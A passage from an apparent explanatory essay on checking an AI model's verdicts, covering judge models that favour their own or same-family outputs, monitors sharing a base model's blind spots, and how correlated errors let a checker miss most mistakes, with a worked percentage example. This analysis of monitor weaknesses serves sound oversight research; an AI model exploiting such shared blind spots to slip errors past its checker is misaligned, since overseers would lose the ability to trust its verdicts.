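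This dispute matters a lot to anyone trying to remove the bias, but less to the lawyer. The mistake gets through whether X approves its wrong answer because the answer is its own or because it doesn't know the right one. Uncertainty may be the more awkward explanation, since X is least able to check itself on the questions where it most needs checking.

Checking with a closely related model may not be enough either. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text. In nine of twelve comparisons among several models based on the same Qwen family, the judge appeared to favour the related model's output. Garg (2026), in *Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?*, found only slight favouritism towards stories by models with the same character or from the same family, but raises the possibility that a monitor could share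 the values and blind spots of the model it monitors if both were built on the same base model.

A fair checker can still have those blind spots. If two companies trained their models on many of the same documents, and those documents played down exit fees, both models might accept "heavy but bearable". Developers can estimate how often X and the checker make the same mistakes by giving them the same questions with known answers. Suppose each is wrong on 20 per cent of the questions. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong on about 4 per cent, and the checker will be right on four-fifths of the questions that X gets wrong. If both are wrong on 15 per cent, the checker will be right on only a quarter of them. Each model's accuracy is the same in both cases, so developers who looked only at accuracy could choose a checker that misses most of X's mistakes.

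People with different evidence are often better checkers than models with similar training. An accountant can read the bakery's books without relying on the lawyer or X, and developers could send her the guesses that affect the most later verdicts. No such records can settle whether a clause is fair, but a lawyer who usually acts for equipment suppliers would probably have different habits from one who usually acts for small businesses. If the two disagreed about a clause, developers could train X on both verdicts so that it learned to report the disagreement instead of one lawyer's answer.
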